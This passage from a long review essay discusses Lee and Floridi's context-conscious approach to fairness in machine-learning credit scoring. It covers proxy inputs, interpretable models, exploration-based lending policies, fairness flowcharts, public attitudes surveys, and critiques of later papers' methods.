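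Any model that scores 0.73 or less therefore has an alternative with equal approval rates and at least as good a score. For example, a model that approves 90% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones scores 0.5, so a lender cannot use its accuracy to justify a gap in approval rates. This is a strong reply to lenders who say that the trade-off is inevitable. But the proof assumes that the bank already knows who would repay, so it shows that a better model exists without showing that anyone could build it from the data they have.

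Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the *least* discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method can find it quickly in every case. Getting close to it is feasible, at least for a lender with full information. The gains in their experiments were modest. They trained 100 random forests on census data about who earns over $50,000 and picked the one with the smallest gap. This narrowed the gap on new data by about 1 percentage point and slightly improved the score. With logistic regression, the gap narrowed by 1.7 points, but the score also fell. They found no reliable improvement on a small German credit dataset. In the random forest test, the model they picked had the smallest gap on new data only 37% of the time.

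They also doubt that anyone can conclusively compare different kinds of model without fresh data, because a complex model may fit the old records well and still predict badly. A bank can set some records aside for this test while developing a model, but a court that examines the model later may have no unused records.

### Which inputs may the bank use?

Lee's second trade-off is between accuracy and interpretability, which is how well a person can see why a model gave its answer. Lenders used to rely on data with an obvious connection to repayment, such as past payments and debts relative to income. Some now use other kinds of data as well. Lee's extreme example is the use of Chinese citizens' browsing history and location to estimate credit risk. Such data can help people with no credit history get credit. But while people can expect an ordinary credit score to improve if they pay their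 bills on time, they cannot know which websites to visit to improve a score based on browsing history.

The essay's other chart, also a sketch, gives a rule for deciding whether to use an input. The more strongly the input acts as a proxy for a protected attribute, the stronger its justification must be, based on how much the lender needs it and how well it explains the outcome. Lee would apply a stricter standard to essential products, such as mortgages, current accounts and car insurance, than to premium credit cards. For essential products, policymakers might require every input to have a reasoned connection to the outcome, not just a correlation with it.

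This rule covers only part of what makes a decision interpretable. A logistic regression that uses browsing history is easy to read, but its inputs make little sense to the applicant. A random forest's calculation is hard to follow even when it uses only income and debts, which are sensible inputs. A lender has to check both the model and the inputs, including how the inputs combine.

Lee and Floridi give an example of how hard the rule is to apply. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures some American mortgages, and loan type is an input in HMDA data. Lee and Floridi trained a logistic regression to predict an applicant's race from the other inputs. For an applicant with median values on the numerical inputs and standard values on the rest, the estimated probability of being Black was 36.16% with an FHA-insured loan and 19.38% without one.

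These percentages describe one made-up applicant, and both are well above the 9.3% of the sample who were Black. The odds ratio is more informative because, in a simple logistic regression, it is the same for every applicant. The odds that an applicant is Black are about 2.4 times as high with an FHA loan as without one.

The same input also predicts the lender's decision, since applications for FHA-insured loans were less likely to succeed. Lee and Floridi regard it as a proxy for risk because these loans cost more, but they cannot confirm this because their data lack repayment records. They also cite an earlier study in which testers posed as borrowers, and lenders more often encouraged the minority testers to consider FHA loans. If that happened in 2011 too, the input partly reflects loan officers' recommendations, and a model that counts it against applicants adds to the effect of those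 recommendations.

Under Lee's strict standard for mortgages, a bank should have to show that FHA insurance still predicts default among applicants with similar incomes and debts. Deleting every input that correlates with race would not work, because all but three inputs in Lee and Floridi's model had a statistically significant association with race. Lee and Floridi recommend that lenders review why their staff suggest FHA loans to some people and not others. This is probably the best remedy, because it changes both what the bank offers and what the model predicts.

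### Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

A bank may not have to give up accuracy to get a model people can understand. The evidence for this trade-off comes mostly from comparisons with older, simpler models. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) starts from a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on several credit datasets. Ensembles, which combine many models as a random forest does, gained 3 to 5 points of AUC, meaning they ranked a good borrower above a bad one in 3 to 5 more of every 100 pairs. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) likewise places XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees, among the best performers, but people need a separate tool to estimate how much each input contributed to XGBoost's answer.

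Newer methods are meant to keep most of this gain in a form people can read. An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input and adds the results, so a loan officer can see exactly how much an applicant's income raised or lowered the score. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes its accuracy as comparable to that of XGBoost and random forests, though this is a general claim, not a result on credit data. Hybrid credit models start with a readable scorecard and add a component for patterns the scorecard misses. A bank that follows Lee's procedure should include models like these on its chart before accepting one that people can't read.

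American lenders must by law tell refused applicants the main reasons for the decision, and those reasons are more useful if applicants can act on them. Fang and colleagues considered a borrower with a credit score of 662 and an income of $92,000, whom their logistic regression would refuse. They calculated five ways the borrower could win approval. Each involved raising the credit score by 6 to 15 points, earning between $7,000 and $99,000 more, and making smaller changes to their debts. All five also required a second person to join the loan, which many applicants could not arrange.

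## How the essay was received and what later work adds

Few researchers have cited the essay. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted nine citing works in 2026. In early 2025 the ACM's web page for the essay listed seven, three of which were versions of Lee and Floridi's mortgage paper. The page also showed 22 downloads over the previous year.

### Four citations from other researchers

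Two of the other four papers are about transport and come from overlapping teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Equality of opportunity in travel behavior prediction with deep neural networks* (Zheng, Wang and Zhao, 2021) uses American survey data to predict how people travel. *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) forecasts hourly demand for services such as Uber across Chicago. Both cite the essay in passing, in a list of evidence that models can discriminate, although the essay contains no new evidence.

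The 2021 paper by Zheng and colleagues comes close to Lee's position without attributing it to the essay. They say that trading accuracy against fairness is a value judgement that may involve ethical debate about what counts as fair in a given context. They take no side in that debate, but they prefer equalised opportunity to demographic parity because, as Lee also objected, parity ignores legitimate reasons for a gap between groups.

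Both papers' results count against Lee's assumption that more complex models tend to harm protected groups. In the travel surveys, a neural network could produce smaller gaps between groups than logistic regression, because it captured relationships the simpler model missed. In Chicago, Zheng and colleagues built a neural network that took account of each area's income and racial make-up. It predicted demand more accurately everywhere, with the largest improvement in disadvantaged areas. These results may not apply to lending, because more accurate forecasts of default may lead a bank to refuse more residents of a poor neighbourhood, whereas more accurate forecasts of demand help the neighbourhood get enough cars.

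The remaining two papers are less closely related to lending. *Critical Tools for Machine Learning* (2022) reports on design workshops that used intersectional theory, which examines how forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism combine. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) classifies ways of evaluating AI systems and lists group fairness and counterfactual fairness as separate criteria.

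### How Lee developed the idea

Lee developed the idea further than anyone else. In *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (2021), Lee, Floridi and the computer scientist Jatinder Singh proposed Key Ethics Indicators, which measure how well a model serves the ethical aims a decision-maker has set for a particular decision. These aims can include people's welfare and autonomy, as well as fairness between groups. For example, a bank might count its loans to first-time borrowers and the refusals that give a reason the applicant can act on. It would then compare its models on those figures, much as the essay compares models on its two axes.

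The decision-maker must also say which causes of inequality it accepts, a step the essay lacks. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) lists talent, genetics and socioeconomic circumstances among the causes of inequality. A bank, for example, has to decide whether to correct for discrimination by employers before it can say what a fair model would do.

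Lee's 2022 doctoral thesis at Cambridge keeps the phrase "context-conscious fairness" and applies it to designing, building, testing and monitoring a model. Monitoring is an important addition because the essay treats the choice of model as a single event. The reversal between the 2011 and 2021 mortgage results shows why a bank might need to repeat the comparison.

Many organisations do not build their own models. In *Out of Context* (2023), Lewicki, Lee, Cobbe and Singh argue that ready-made AI services often conflict with fairness that depends on context. The supplier sells one product for many uses and may know little about any of them, while the customer may be unable to inspect or change the model. A bank using such a service would struggle to follow the essay's procedure, because it could not build several versions of the model or choose their inputs.

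### Lending to learn who would repay

The 2026 paper does not cite the essay, but it also addresses the problem that a bank never sees whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. Lee and colleagues explain how this problem can get worse over time. A bank that has made few loans to a group is unsure about its members and refuses many of them, so it never collects the data that would reduce its uncertainty. The proposed remedy is exploration, which means approving some borderline applicants partly to learn whether they repay.

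Suppose a bank requires a 70% chance of repayment. It estimates one applicant's chance at 65%, with a margin of error from 63% to 67%. Another applicant belongs to a group with few past loans, and the bank estimates their chance at 62%, with a margin from 50% to 74%. A plain cut-off rejects both. Under one form of exploration, the second applicant enters a draw for extra loans because their margin of error includes 70%. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from affirmative action, since the bank is responding to its own uncertainty and gives no preference to a group as such.

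They tested five lending policies on 20,000 simulated applicants who arrived in successive quarters. All five used logistic regression:

- The plain cut-off approves people on their estimated chance of repayment alone.
- Random exploration also approves some borderline applicants at random.
- Weighted exploration favours the borderline applicants with the better estimated chances.
- Uncertainty-aware exploration draws at random from applicants whose margin of error includes the cut-off.
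- Counterfactual utility uses no random approvals, but trains the model to consider the estimated gains and losses on loans the bank did not make.

Because the data were simulated, the researchers knew how refused applicants would have behaved. They could also add particular kinds of bias, such as lower incomes in one group, false repayment records, or a distorted measure of income.

In the main results, counterfactual utility narrowed gaps between groups far more than the other policies did when the bias affected repayment outcomes. Lee and colleagues say it did so with little or no loss of profit. But in their appendix, which covers a wider set of conditions, counterfactual utility was consistently the least profitable policy, and weighted exploration was the most profitable in nearly every condition. Counterfactual utility also ranked worst on fairness when the measure of income was distorted,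 because its estimates reproduced the distortion.

All five policies left large gaps when the distorted measure interacted with group membership, and none reliably prevented large gaps in equalised opportunity. The plain cut-off was not the most profitable policy, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its lack of data on the minority group. A bank may therefore have a commercial reason to explore, at least in a market like the simulated one.

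These results support choosing a policy according to the kind of bias present, but a real bank would find that hard. The researchers knew which bias they had added and measured fairness against the true outcomes, neither of which a bank can see. The simulated bank also began with a full quarter in which it knew whether every applicant would repay. To get such data, a real bank would have to lend to every applicant and lose money on those who defaulted.

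The formula for counterfactual utility also has a problem. If *p* is the chance of repayment, *g* the gain on a good loan and *l* the loss on a bad one, a loan is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* on average. The formula used for training adds the same amount when the bank *refuses* the applicant. With an 80% chance of repayment, a gain of £400 and a loss of £1,000, the bank scores £120 on average whether it approves or refuses, so it has no reason to approve. The definition of utility given earlier in the paper does penalise refusing someone who would repay. The training formula may be a misprint, but if the simulations used it, the results for this policy do not test the idea Lee and colleagues describe.

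The group labels are inconsistent too. In the main text, group 0 is the disadvantaged minority, but the equations in the appendix lower the incomes and scores of group 1. This may be only a labelling error, but it makes it harder to check which group gained from each policy.

Exploration also means that two applicants with identical details can get different decisions. Lee and colleagues accept that this might break anti-discrimination law in some places and that customers might consider it unfair. They leave the legal question to later work and present the policies as illustrations, not as something a bank could adopt now.

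### A flowchart for choosing a definition

Lee tells decision-makers to consider the context but gives no rule for choosing a definition of fairness based on the facts of a decision. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) offer such a rule in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, as a flowchart based on twelve criteria. The choice depends, for example, on whether the data may be biased, whether equal outcomes are required, whether the groups differ in how often the predicted event happens, and which kind of error does more harm.

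They apply the flowchart to three cases. For a model that screens CVs, it leads to demographic parity, because most jurisdictions require some equity in hiring. For a spam filter that might favour one political party, it leads to comparing accuracy between the parties' emails. For predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, it leads to predicting a probability instead of a yes or no, then comparing how well the model ranks people within each group.

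Barr and colleagues illustrate the main difficulty in the prison case with an example about thieves. Suppose 90% of professional thieves reoffend and 10% of amateurs do, and a model labels every professional as high risk. One group has 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other has the reverse. Of the people who would not reoffend, the model wrongly labels 53% as high risk in the first group and 1% in the second, although it labels professionals the same way in both. Barr and colleagues conclude that when groups differ this much, one cannot tell from a gap in error rates whether a model is unfair.

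This would rule out equalised opportunity for many lending decisions. That seems too strict, since a perfect model would still pass, and a gap can alert a bank to a problem worth investigating.

The guide mentions lending in passing, outside its three worked cases, noting that changing interest rates affect who qualifies for a mortgage and that wrong predictions about repayment are costly. If most applicants repay, those answers to the flowchart's questions seem to lead to a comparison of each group's precision-recall curve, which shows how well a model finds the people who will repay without including too many who won't. But a model that guessed at random would score about 0.60 in a group where 60% repay and 0.30 in a group where 30% do. The recommended measure would therefore bring back the problem of unequal repayment rates that the flowchart is supposed to avoid.

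Barr and colleagues warn that their flowchart may be too prescriptive in some cases and that they drew mostly on Western research. The flowchart is still useful as a list of questions. A bank that answered them in writing would have to state assumptions that it could leave vague if it followed only the essay.

### What people consider fair

Surveys can show whether people outside the bank also think that fairness depends on the decision. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 777 people in the United States, who each considered one of four decisions: a mortgage, a job application, a prison sentence or medical insurance. In the mortgage case, 72.5% found it acceptable for a person to assess the risk, and 46.2% for an automated system to do so.

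The participants then chose between pairs of goals. When they had to choose between reducing bias and protecting privacy by hiding whose records had trained the system, 76% put fairness first in hiring, but only 40% did for mortgages. The type of decision may not explain this difference, because the private information concerned criminal records in the hiring case and membership of a minority in the mortgage case.

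The choice between fairness and accuracy is closer to Lee's subject, and the setting made less difference to it. In each of the four cases most people chose accuracy, from 68% in hiring to 80% in sentencing, with 75% for mortgages. The mortgage result does not show that three-quarters of Americans would accept racial bias in exchange for a more accurate lending model, because Bosri and colleagues described the bias as favouring brunettes, who have no comparable history of exclusion from credit, and offered no neutral answer.

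The apparent cause of a gap also affects people's judgements. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) described a cancer prediction system to 85 people, most with some technical training. Participants saw how much data each of two racial groups had and how accurate a model was when trained on each group separately. They then rated three combined models. One had the higher of the two accuracies for both groups, one had the average for both, and one kept the original difference.

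Participants preferred equal accuracy in the combined model when the separate models were equally accurate, but tended to rate the unequal model as fairest when the separate models differed by 10 percentage points. This preference was clearest when the group with less data had the more accurate model, because a shortage of data could not explain the other group's worse result. The ratings of the three models did not differ significantly when the group with more data had the more accurate model.

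Tong and colleagues conclude that people may accept a gap if they believe it has a legitimate cause, which is close to Lee's reason for rejecting parity as a general rule. But some of these judgements are hard to defend. If separate models were 88% accurate for one race and 78% for the other, a combined model that was 88% accurate for both would help the second group without harming the first. Participants facing choices like this still tended to prefer the unequal option. The researchers suggest that people treated the original figures as a reference point. If so, a bank could influence what the public considers fair by choosing which figures to show first.

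### Who sets the weights?

The main objection to context-conscious fairness is that it may let a bank call any profitable choice fair. If the bank decides how much weight to give each additional refusal of a minority applicant, it can set that weight low and pick the model it already wanted. Even a flawed universal rule would let outsiders check whether the bank had met it.

Lee and Floridi reply that their method makes the choice explicit. The bank has to show which models it considered and what it gave up by choosing one, and a regulator can question that choice. This is better than reporting only the model's accuracy. It also exposes the choice of fairness test, which a fixed rule can hide.

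But the reply works only if a regulator sees the chart and has the power and the will to act. The bank also decides which measures the chart shows. A chart of approvals and overall accuracy would not have shown the overcharging of women that Coots and colleagues found.

Lee and Floridi accept that the analysis must include other stakeholders' aims as well as the lender's. Lee and colleagues also recommend discussing with key stakeholders which inequalities to correct, but they leave the decision with the decision-maker. Applicants who are only consulted cannot overrule the bank, and averaging everyone's views can hide those of the people most at risk. In the survey by Bosri and colleagues, participants from minority groups found automated risk assessment in sentencing less acceptable than others did. This difference was only just statistically significant and did not appear for mortgages.

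A regulator could answer much of the objection by requiring every lender to report the same few measures, such as approval rates and pricing errors by group, and to keep a record of the models it rejected. The lender would still weigh the trade-offs for its own market, but it could no longer leave out the measures that made its preferred model look bad.
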